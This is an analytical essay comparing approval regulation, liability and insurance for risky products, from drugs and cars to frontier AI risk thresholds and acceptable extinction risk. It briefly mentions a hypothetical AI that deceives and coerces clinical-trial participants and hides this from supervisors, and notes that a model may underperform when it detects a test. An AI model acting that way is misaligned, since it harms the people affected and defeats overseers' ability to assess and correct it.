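An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for more evidence than patients' interests justify. Montazerhodjat and Lo offer a way to estimate this bias by running their calculation in reverse to find which disease would make a conventional trial the best choice. For a trial with a 2.5 percent false-positive rate that detects 90 percent of working drugs, that disease would have about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, less than a third of the score they give to side effects. Hardly any deadly disease is that mild. Fear of blame may not be the reason, however, since they also note that statisticians took these conventional error rates from industrial quality control, where a wrong rejection means discarding a good part.

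Regulators also have a good reason to worry more about false approvals. A drug that turns out to be dangerous can make patients distrust safe drugs too, and the calculation leaves out that harm.

The harm from delay is sometimes visible. Patients with a known fatal illness can organise and demand faster decisions, and they helped to bring about the 1992 deadlines. Congress can see a missed deadline at once, whereas the harm from a hurried approval may take years to appear. The deadlines may therefore have corrected a bias towards delay by creating a bias towards hurried approval.

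### Harm that arrives one patient at a time

A drug can kill as many people as a plane crash or a reactor accident, but it usually kills them separately. If a side effect kills 1 patient in 10,000 and two million people start taking the drug each year, about four people die each week, in different hospitals. If the FDA notices the pattern and the company withdraws the drug after six months, about 100 people will have died. If it takes five years, as with Vioxx, about 1,000 will have died. The total depends on how quickly someone notices the deaths as well as on how dangerous the drug is.

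Drug regulators can approve a drug on incomplete evidence, watch the first patients closely and stop sales if something goes wrong. Nuclear regulators largely lack this option because a large release of radiation may do most of its damage before anyone can learn from it. Aviation is in between, since the FAA can ground a fleet after a crash, but by then everyone aboard the first plane may have died.

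The FDA can accept the risk of approving a drug without knowing its rarest side effects because it will usually get a chance to correct a mistake by withdrawing the drug from the market. With most drugs, new injuries stop soon after patients stop taking them. Withdrawal does not help people the drug has already injured, however, and an opioid addiction can outlast the prescription that started it.

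## When approval before sale works better than liability or recall

Legislatures require approval for drugs, aircraft and reactors but rely only on recalls and lawsuits for many other products. Economists who compare these tools mostly ask practical questions, such as whether the company could pay for the harm and whether a test could have predicted it.

### Shavell's four considerations

A company that must pay for all the harm its product does has a reason to prevent that harm whenever prevention costs less than the harm would. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that determine whether liability works better than safety rules set in advance.

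One factor is whether the company or the regulator knows more about the product's risks. The company usually does, which favours liability, because liability leaves the company to decide which precautions are worth their cost. The regulator may know more when a hazard takes expensive research to understand, or when it sees every company's accidents while each company sees only its own.

Liability also works only if the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $10 million. It would turn down a $20 million safety measure that eliminated the risk. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Japanese law made the owner of Fukushima Daiichi liable without limit for nuclear accidents. After the 2011 meltdowns,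 the government estimated the total cost at more than 20 trillion yen (roughly $190 billion) and had to take control of the company to keep it solvent.

A company that can pay may still avoid being sued, for example because a disease appears decades after the exposure that caused it. Shavell (2008) writes in *Liability for Accidents* that courts could in principle correct for this by raising damages. If only one victim in four wins a case, each award should be four times the harm. But higher awards do not further deter a company that could not pay the ordinary ones.

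The last consideration is administrative cost. Lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that they consume a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. But those costs arise only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator also spends money reviewing harmless products. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a 1994 chapter from the National Academy of Engineering, concludes that lawsuits may therefore be better than regulation for very unlikely events. That would count against approval for rare catastrophes, but reviewers' salaries hardly matter if a handful of companies each release a few products a year and one accident could cost a trillion dollars.

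Shavell developed the comparison further in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). In the model, neither tool reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators lack perfect information, some companies can't pay for the harm they cause, and others are never sued. Neither tool is always better, and using both together generally works best.

"Regulation" in this comparison covers any safety rule, including a speed limit. Shavell's considerations can show that the state should act before anyone is hurt, but they don't show that a company should have to wait for permission.

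### Harm that nobody can undo

The case for waiting is stronger when a mistake is permanent. Suppose a product would bring $1 billion a year for ten years if it is safe. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous and would do $2 billion of damage a year instead. A year of research would show whether it is safe.

If the company sells the product now and withdraws it after a year if it proves dangerous, the expected value is

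0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = $8.8 billion.

Waiting for the research gives up the first year's benefit and is worth 0.9 × 9, or $8.1 billion. So the company should sell now. But if nobody can withdraw the product, a dangerous one does damage for all ten years, and selling now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = $7 billion.

Waiting is now better by $1.1 billion, even though selling at once would still do more good than harm on average.

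This calculation assumes that researchers can learn the answer without selling the product. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become clearer only after they begin. Two merged companies, for instance, are hard to separate again. In such cases, a regulator may learn very little by delay alone. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, takes a similar view of AI. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote him as saying that the only way to address its risks properly is to "ship product and learn". That is a good reason to release a product whose early failures are small, but not one whose first failure could be catastrophic.

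### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a regulator that can keep learning about a product after approving it. A company tests its product at its own expense, and everyone sees the results. The product goes on sale if the estimated chance that it is good rises above one threshold, and the company gives up if the estimate falls below another. After launch, evidence continues to arrive from the market, and the product is withdrawn if the estimate drops below a third threshold.

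The legal tools differ in who controls these thresholds. Under liability, the company controls all three but pays damages for as long as it sells a bad product. Under withdrawal regulation, the company decides when to launch and the regulator decides when sales must stop. Under approval, the regulator decides both, and the company decides only when to abandon testing.

The best choice depends on how much of the product's benefit the company keeps. If the company keeps all the benefit, making it pay for all the harm gives it the same incentives as society, and approval adds nothing. Its incentives differ from society's for products such as vaccines, which also protect people who never bought them.

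Suppose a good vaccine is worth $100 million a year to society, including $30 million in profit for its maker. A bad one earns the same profit but does $130 million of harm to other people. If the maker must pay for all that harm, it gains $30 million a year from a good vaccine and loses $100 million from a bad one. Leaving aside the value of learning more, it would sell only if it were at least 77 percent sure that the vaccine was good. Society stands to gain or lose $100 million, so it should want the vaccine sold whenever the chance that it is good is above 50 percent.

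Cutting the damages to $60 million a year would fix that problem, because the maker would then gain or lose $30 million and would also break even at 50 percent. But the maker would test too little, because it would pay the full cost of testing while its gain or loss would be only 30 percent of society's. Approval works better here because the regulator can control launch and withdrawal without taking away the profit that pays for the tests. Henry and colleagues find that when the benefit to others is large enough, the best policy is to drop liability and make the approval standard somewhat lenient to encourage testing.

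They argue that real industries roughly follow this pattern. Ordinary products, which bring little benefit to outsiders, depend on liability. Aircraft face both liability and an approval process that the authors consider lenient, while drugs face long trials and few successful lawsuits. American courts have disagreed about whether approval should protect a maker from lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that it did for certain medical devices, and in 2009 that it did not for drug labels.

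In this model, severe danger alone does not justify requiring approval before sale. But the model assumes that a company can pay whatever it owes and, in its main version, that harm builds up gradually while the product is on sale. Neither assumption fits a product that could do all its damage in one day. The paper acknowledges that after a single sudden accident the harm is already done, so the threat of damages would no longer lead the company to withdraw the product.

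### How good a test has to be

An approval regime also needs a test that can distinguish dangerous products from safe ones. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

A product is dangerous with probability p. It brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is dangerous. A test costs c, wrongly fails safe products at rate a and wrongly passes dangerous ones at rate b. A regulator has three options, with these expected values:

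- release without a test: (1 − p)B − pL
- test, then release if the product passes: (1 − p)(1 − a)B − pbL − c
- no release: 0

Testing is better than free release when

p(1 − b)L > (1 − p)aB + c.

The left side is the loss the test prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost when safe products fail the test, plus the cost of testing.

Let p = 0.001, B = 1, a = 0.2 and c = 0.05. The table compares a good test, which passes 20 percent of dangerous products, with a weak one, which passes 60 percent.

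| Loss if dangerous (L) | Free release | Good test (b = 0.2) | Weak test (b = 0.6) | No release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −9.00 | −1.25 | −5.25 | 0 |

At a loss of 500, only the good test is better than free release. At a loss of 10,000, even the good test is worse than keeping the product off the market, because it prevents 80 percent of the expected loss but the remaining 20 percent outweighs all the benefits.

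Approval is therefore the best option only for a middle range of losses, from about 310 to 3,750 with the good test and from about 625 to 1,250 with the weak one. A test that passed 1 percent of dangerous products would raise the upper limit to about 75,000. When losses are large, approval is best only if the test is good enough for losses of that size. Otherwise, prohibition is better. For a loss of one million, a test with the same cost and rate of false rejections would justify release only if it passed fewer than 1 in 1,300 dangerous products.

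A ban can be temporary. Suppose a test that passed only 5 percent of dangerous products became available next year. Approval would then be worthwhile where the loss is 10,000, with an expected value of about 0.25. A ban until then would illustrate the value of waiting.

The probability of danger matters as much as the size of the loss. If p were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the good test would be worth using at a loss of 10,000. Two people who agree about everything else could still disagree about whether to approve products or ban them if one thinks danger is ten times more likely. The model also leaves out some of the value of testing, since a company that expects a hard test has a reason to build a safer product.

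When p is 0.001, the good test also rejects about 250 safe products for every dangerous one. The test is worthwhile if the loss is 500, but the makers of the safe products it rejects would have reason to object.

### Cars, exhaust and supplements

Low tolerance for harm does not seem to explain which products need approval before sale, because some of the deadliest don't need it everywhere. Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, yet carmakers there certify their own cars, though the regulator buys some to test. In the European Union, a carmaker needs type approval from a national authority before it can sell a new model.

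Europeans die on the roads much less often than Americans, but approval before sale probably explains little of the difference. Europeans drive less, and often in smaller vehicles. In a federal survey of American crashes from 2005 to 2007, investigators assigned the critical reason to the vehicle in only about 2 percent of cases. Many carmakers also sell on both continents.

Shavell's considerations explain fairly well why the United States can do without approving cars before sale. Large carmakers can pay for most of the harm their defects do, and victims usually know which car was involved. Anyone can buy a car and crash-test it. Defects also tend to show up in a few cars before they hurt many people. These conditions make self-certification workable, but they don't rule out approval, which Europe requires.

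In the United States, a new car model needs approval for its exhaust but not for its brakes. The Environmental Protection Agency must certify that the model meets pollution limits before the company may sell it. Someone with asthma can't prove which make of car caused it, so lawsuits would do little to reduce pollution. A general tolerance for risk from cars can't explain why the rules for exhaust and brakes differ.

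Approval did not prevent fraud. By 2015, Volkswagen had sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised the official test and reduced emissions during the test. Outside researchers discovered the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on the road.

The light regulation of dietary supplements is harder to explain on economic grounds. Under a 1994 law, companies can sell them in the United States without FDA approval, though they must notify the agency before selling certain new ingredients. To remove a supplement as unsafe, the FDA has to show that it poses a significant or unreasonable risk. The agency proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant sold for weight loss, in 1997, but did not ban it until 2004, after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Many supplement makers are too small to pay large damages, and a patient with liver failure may not know which pill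 caused it, so Shavell's reasoning suggests stricter control.

Politics probably explains more. Manufacturers and their customers campaigned hard for the 1994 law, and no disaster like thalidomide had created pressure against it. Melatonin, a hormone people take to help them sleep, is sold in American supermarkets but needs a prescription in Britain. The two countries seem unlikely to differ that widely in how much harm from sleeping pills they would accept.

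Regulators can also require approval while tolerating a lot of harm, as they do for cancer drugs. When their tolerance is very low, governments can ban a product instead. They accept almost no risk from biological weapons, and most have agreed by treaty not to make them.

### Conditions for approval

These cases and models suggest that approval works best when several conditions hold:

- **Liability is too weak.** The company could not pay for the harm, or victims could not trace it to the product.
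- **Recall would come too late.** Most of the harm would happen before anyone noticed, or would continue after the product left the market.
- **A good enough test exists.** It passes few dangerous products relative to the size of the possible loss, and a company can't beat it by making the product behave differently during the test.
- **The regulator can judge the evidence.** It has the expertise and access to notice when the company is wrong.
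- **The product has a clear release and then stays much the same.** An aircraft design changes slowly, but a company can update software overnight.
- **The regulator can close other routes to the public.** The FDA's refusal of thalidomide, for example, did not keep it from all American patients.
- **Delay costs less than the harm it prevents.** This is more likely when people have a good alternative to the product.

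An approval regime can be reasonable even if an industry doesn't meet all of these conditions. Nuclear regulators, for example, have to rely on calculated meltdown rates for new designs. For frontier AI, much of the legal debate is about whether liability is too weak.

### Making AI developers pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that courts can adapt liability to catastrophic risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he accepts that nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. He proposes that AI developers pay for the risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that suggests a far worse one could have happened.

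His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

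Weil would have the court award this sum as punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the harm done. Each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

The example leaves out the chance that no near miss happens. If the company expected only a 10 percent chance of one when it released the system, it would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages, a tenth of the expected cost of the catastrophe. Under Shavell's rule for companies that often escape suit, the award should be $20 billion. Many companies could not pay that much, so the judgment-proof problem would return at a smaller scale.

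American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an earlier summary of the proposal, Weil notes that no court has based such an award on harm that never happened. He also wants strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Otherwise victims would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and under current law a decision not to build the system would not count as one. Legislation could make all these changes, but the European Union moved in the other direction in early 2025, when it abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic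 Liability*).

Weil's best argument against approval is that a regulator has to estimate the chance of catastrophe before release, while a jury can do so after seeing how the system failed. He also thinks rules mostly enforce known safety practices, whereas strict liability rewards companies for finding new ones.

Weil concedes that the scheme would work badly if developers expected few near misses. It could also fail if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents did little to prevent large ones. A company might then train its systems to avoid embarrassing failures and leave the risk of catastrophe almost unchanged. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but there is also little evidence against them.

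He also argues that no rules short of a global ban on models above some level of ability could guarantee the safety of highly capable AI. If he is right, tests would pass too many dangerous models. In the illustrative model, a bad test combined with an enormous loss favours keeping the product off the market, but liability would still leave that decision to the developer.

Even a developer that could pay for all the harm it caused might make the wrong decision if it underestimated the risk. If a regulator puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.2 percent and the developer puts it at 0.002 percent, the developer expects to pay $20 million in damages instead of $2 billion. Guerreiro and colleagues show that liability fails in this situation, and that the regulator can't fix the problem with a tax unless it knows what each developer believes. In their model, the best policy is to require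 a limited trial release when the risk is uncertain, and then to approve or forbid a wider one. If the release is irreversible, the regulator should permit or forbid it according to its expected value.

This result depends on whose beliefs about the risk are right. The authors measure success by the regulator's estimate of the risk, so if an overly fearful regulator blocked useful AI models, that would count as a success. They also assume that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which makes a small trial fairly safe. That assumption seems reasonable for misinformation, but if an AI model could help one person make a biological weapon, a trial with 1,000 users might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

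### What insurance can cover

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or raise enough money to insure itself, could not release its model. The requirement would bring in a more cautious decision-maker, which would help if a developer underestimated the risk or expected no near misses. Weil calls it something of a hybrid between liability and advance regulation. In practice, it would be close to an approval regime in which private companies make most of the decisions.

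But insurers also have limited money. Suppose the law required $10 billion of cover and the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe was 0.2 percent. The insurer would expect to pay out

0.002 × $10 billion = $20 million,

or 1 percent of the expected harm. Its premium would reflect that $20 million, and nobody would charge the developer for the other 99 percent. The insurer might still insist on good safety practices, since it would not want to lose $10 billion, but it would have no financial reason to care whether the damage was $10 billion or $1 trillion.

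The American nuclear industry has worked under such a limit since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit how much damage an accident can do. Nuclear operators also need a licence, so their safety does not depend on liability alone. Weil rejects this model for AI because he thinks regulators know how to make reactors safe but not how to make advanced AI safe.

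Insurers already cover some harm from AI. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI accident seen so far. That may not last. Guerreiro and colleagues cite efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from corporate policies. Insurers also have little data, from past claims or elsewhere, for pricing coverage of a catastrophe that has never happened.

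Liability may also discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of lawsuits gives them a reason not to investigate or disclose poorly understood risks, although society depends heavily on them to do so. Weil's proposal could make this worse, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use an engineer's memo estimating a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe to ask for $2 billion.

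An approval regime can require a developer to investigate risks before selling anything, but the developer would still have a reason to choose tests it expects to pass. Ramakrishnan would therefore give government bodies or neutral outside experts the power to check that developers investigate and reduce the risks properly. He would also keep negligence law, so that people injured by a model could still sue.

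## How much risk from frontier AI is acceptable, and who has proposed limits

Frontier AI developers usually rely on capability thresholds, not risk limits, to decide whether to add safeguards or hold back a model, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

### Why developers measure ability

A limit on the probability of harm would account for differences in risk that a capability threshold misses. Suppose two companies each have a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon. One lets 50 vetted laboratories use its model, and the other lets anyone download it. Both models have crossed the same capability threshold, but the second creates far more risk. The risk can also rise while the model stays the same, for instance if more criminals learn to use it.

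Developers have a practical reason to prefer thresholds. Before releasing a model, they can test whether it finds flaws in software, but no accident records exist for it yet.

That advantage shrinks if the wording is vague. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed this threshold. Anthropic also said that many existing models would pass its higher threshold, for help with novel weapons, if the wording were taken literally, and that it would probably revise the wording.

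### What companies say they will not accept

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) and other reviews collect company policies that differ in both what they measure and how strict they are.

| Company and date of policy | What the company treats as the line |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
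| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| Meta, 2025 | Named outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated long-running scams |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Magic, 2024 | An expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws falls at least tenfold |
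| Anthropic, February 2026 | No threshold for cyberattacks |

None of these companies says what probability of harm it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm but doesn't say whether it would tolerate a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a billion chance of it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's 34 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability or documented how it had chosen that tolerance. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model.

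These scores are based on published documents, and a company may be more careful in practice than its documents suggest. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the third-ranked policy. Aviation and nuclear power also had decades to develop their standards, though that is a weaker excuse for companies whose policies became vaguer. Google DeepMind's earlier policy gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The 2025 version refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which an outsider can't check.

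### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Several companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk that it adds to a baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons measures a model's help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy also allows comparisons with competitors' models, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. These baselines rise whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

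If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, a company that withholds its own prevents little harm and loses customers to less cautious competitors. This reasoning is sound for each company alone, but every company can use it, which leaves nobody responsible for the total risk.

Suppose existing models create a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and a company may release a new model if it raises that total by no more than 10 percent. Every model raises it by exactly 10 percent, so every model passes. After 24 releases, the total has grown by a factor of

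1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8,

to about 1 in 1,000 a year. Six companies that each release four models a year would get there in one year. If the rule instead measured the increase from the original 1 in 10,000, the first model would pass and the second would fail.

European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe overall, so their baseline can only move towards more safety. The versions of this comparison that AI developers use allow risk to increase each time.

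### A dollar limit for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the companies' different wordings into common minimum standards. For misuse, they start from the expected harm in a year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

They take an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million each. That makes $100 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add 10 percent more attempts, of which 60 percent would succeed:

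5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

The 60 percent comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten tries. The total across all ten kinds of attack depends heavily on who can use the model.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
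| Anyone can use it through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Only vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Only the developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53. To keep the totals below that figure, safeguards would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access.

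A $1 billion risk limit is hard to defend. As the researchers acknowledge, California's figure applies to a single incident, while these totals add up a year of mostly small crimes. About 73 percent of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, simple malware and similar low-skill attacks. By their calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, so a strict $1 billion limit would also rule out public access to much weaker models. The calculation leaves out a model's benefits, including its help to defenders.

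The researchers acknowledge that most of the inputs are also guesses. In the ransomware example, multiplying separate estimates for each stage of the attack gives a success rate of 8 percent instead of 60 percent.

Under their proposed minimum standard, which does not depend on the dollar figures, a developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the whole simulated attack at all, using a fixed amount of computation. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to avoid reacting to a fluke, but with the statistical method they chose, a single success meets that requirement. The number of tries matters more, and they do not specify it. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing ten tries in a row.

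A common standard would still have made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in two of ten tries, and OpenAI's policy led it to add safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company was free to decide what precautions to take, if any.

### Why there is no number for biological weapons

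The same method gave no limit for biological weapons. Police and companies record many cyberattacks every year, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of how many people would attempt one, how many would succeed or how much harm the attacks would do.

Anterola and colleagues divide such an attack into stages, from planning to release, and multiply the chances of success at each. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at planning and a 10 percent chance at each of three physical stages. The chance of completing all four is 1 in 2,000. A model that made the planning perfect would only double that, to 1 in 1,000. If AI and laboratory robots instead raised the chance of success at one physical stage from 10 to 80 percent, the overall chance would rise to 1 in 250. Many current tests measure the planning stage, where models have little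 left to gain.

There is little evidence about the whole process. In trials with experts, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 raised the scores of their written protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, both below the company's warning level of 2. A later model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trend is unclear because the samples were small and a model may underperform when it detects a test.

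The researchers therefore describe only what a future limit should look like. It would apply when experts estimate that a model at least doubles the chance of a successful attack, with most of the increase coming from the attack's physical stages. But a doubling can't serve as a risk limit without a starting probability, because doubling a 1 in a billion chance adds far less risk than doubling a 1 in 100 chance.

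### A speed limit for AI research

AI systems that do AI research could make all the other risks grow faster. Anterola and colleagues see no way yet to calculate the resulting harm, so they propose a threshold for the rate of progress, based on what three companies have already written. Anthropic's threshold is an observed or expected doubling of the usual rate. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Google DeepMind gives no figure.

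The researchers treat the first two as equivalent. At double the usual rate, a year brings one extra year of progress. At five times the usual rate, three months bring

(5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

of extra progress. They propose the OpenAI version as the common minimum, with three months as the shortest period.

One measure of AI progress is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score on it rose by 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. The rate between two earlier Claude models, released about a year apart, was 16 points a year. Progress had become about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times.

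The two thresholds are equivalent only if the faster progress lasts exactly three months. Progress at four times the usual rate for a whole year would bring three extra years of progress. That would far exceed Anthropic's threshold but never cross the proposed one. A minimum that every company has already accepted is easy to agree on, but it will tend to be no stricter than the laxest company's limit. It also doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable.

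### Official and campaigners' numbers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the companies' own policies, but it doesn't set a numerical limit on risk either. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, signatories must apply acceptance criteria and justify their decision to release a model. If the risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards, stop the release or withdraw the model.

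The criteria must include a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed some of its abilities, or users get around the safeguards. The margin is easy to apply to a numerical limit. If the limit is 1 in a million and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the developer should accept only estimates below 1 in 10 million. But the code also lets developers describe risks in words such as "moderate" or "critical", and it is unclear how wide a margin below "critical" should be. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave the margin out.

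The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed an actual limit. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. (Shortform's summary of a podcast with him confirms that he means a yearly figure.)

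Russell's starting point is stricter than actual policy, since the American benchmark for severe reactor damage is 1 in 10,000 a year. Applying his ratios to that benchmark would give a limit for extinction of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Scaling down HSE's limit for 50 deaths in proportion to eight billion deaths would instead give 1 in 800 billion. These two methods differ by a factor of up to eight million, so precedents from other industries can't determine the limit on their own. Russell's range is best read as a judgement about how much worse extinction is than a meltdown. According to NDTV, he has also asked governments to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence.

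### What estimates of catastrophe can support

Russell compares his limit with AI executives' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, such as 10 percent from Google's Sundar Pichai and 25 percent from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He concludes that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. His range is correct if a 10 percent risk is spread over a century, which is 1 in 1,000 a year. If that 10 percent risk were spread over the next decade instead, AI would be up to ten million times too dangerous.

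Other estimates range from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The audience at the event, held at Harvard, gave a median of about 50 percent. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

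Survey results depend partly on who answers. Someone who attends a talk on extinction is probably more worried than average. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI society, declined to take part in the researchers' survey because he thought many of its questions assumed a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. They may be less concerned because they know less, or they may never have studied a danger they considered far-fetched.

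Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that a risk estimate needs a defined hazard and that "AI" is too imprecise to be one. This is a serious problem for regulators, who have to decide about one model at a time. If the estimated chance of catastrophe from all future AI is 5 percent, they still don't know how much of that risk comes from the model under review, or how much would remain if they blocked it. The estimates also include guesses about how governments will respond, so a forecaster may give a low figure because they expect strict regulation.

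Expert estimates of the risk can still justify demanding evidence from developers, though they can't take the place of evidence about a particular model. Even LeCun's upper bound of 0.01 percent, spread over a century, would be 1 in a million a year, a hundred times Russell's looser limit. A society that adopted a limit that low could not rely on expert opinion to show that AI met it.

Rethink Priorities' *AI surveys* put the American public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century at 15 percent and the mean at 26 percent, although the most common answer was around 1 percent. These figures show how much risk people expect, not how much they would accept. To measure that, researchers would have to ask what chance of catastrophe people would tolerate in return for stated benefits, much as Fischhoff and colleagues asked about 30 other activities and technologies in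 1978.

### Growth against extinction

A low limit on risk may mean giving up a great deal if AI would make people much richer or help them live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones modelled the trade-off between faster growth from AI and a chance that it kills everyone. How much risk is acceptable in his model depends largely on how much people still gain from extra income once they are rich.

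A one-step version shows why. Suppose life at today's income is worth 6 units, extinction is worth 0, and AI would multiply everyone's income by ten. If each 1 percent rise in income always adds about 0.01 units, the tenfold increase adds 2.3. People would then gain on average from any gamble with a chance of extinction below

1 − 6/8.3 ≈ 28 percent.

But suppose extra income matters less as people get richer, so that no increase, however large, could add more than 1 unit. Then they should refuse any gamble with a risk above 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent. If they could gain at most 0.1 units, the maximum risk would be 1.6 percent. All three figures are millions of times higher than Russell's limit, though his is per year and these are for a single gamble.

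Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI would also lengthen lives, because there would then be lives on both sides. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number, each year of delay would cost 30 million lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a year's delay would save lives on average only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points.

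The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the same kind of reasoning to argue for caution. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he points out that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives on average.

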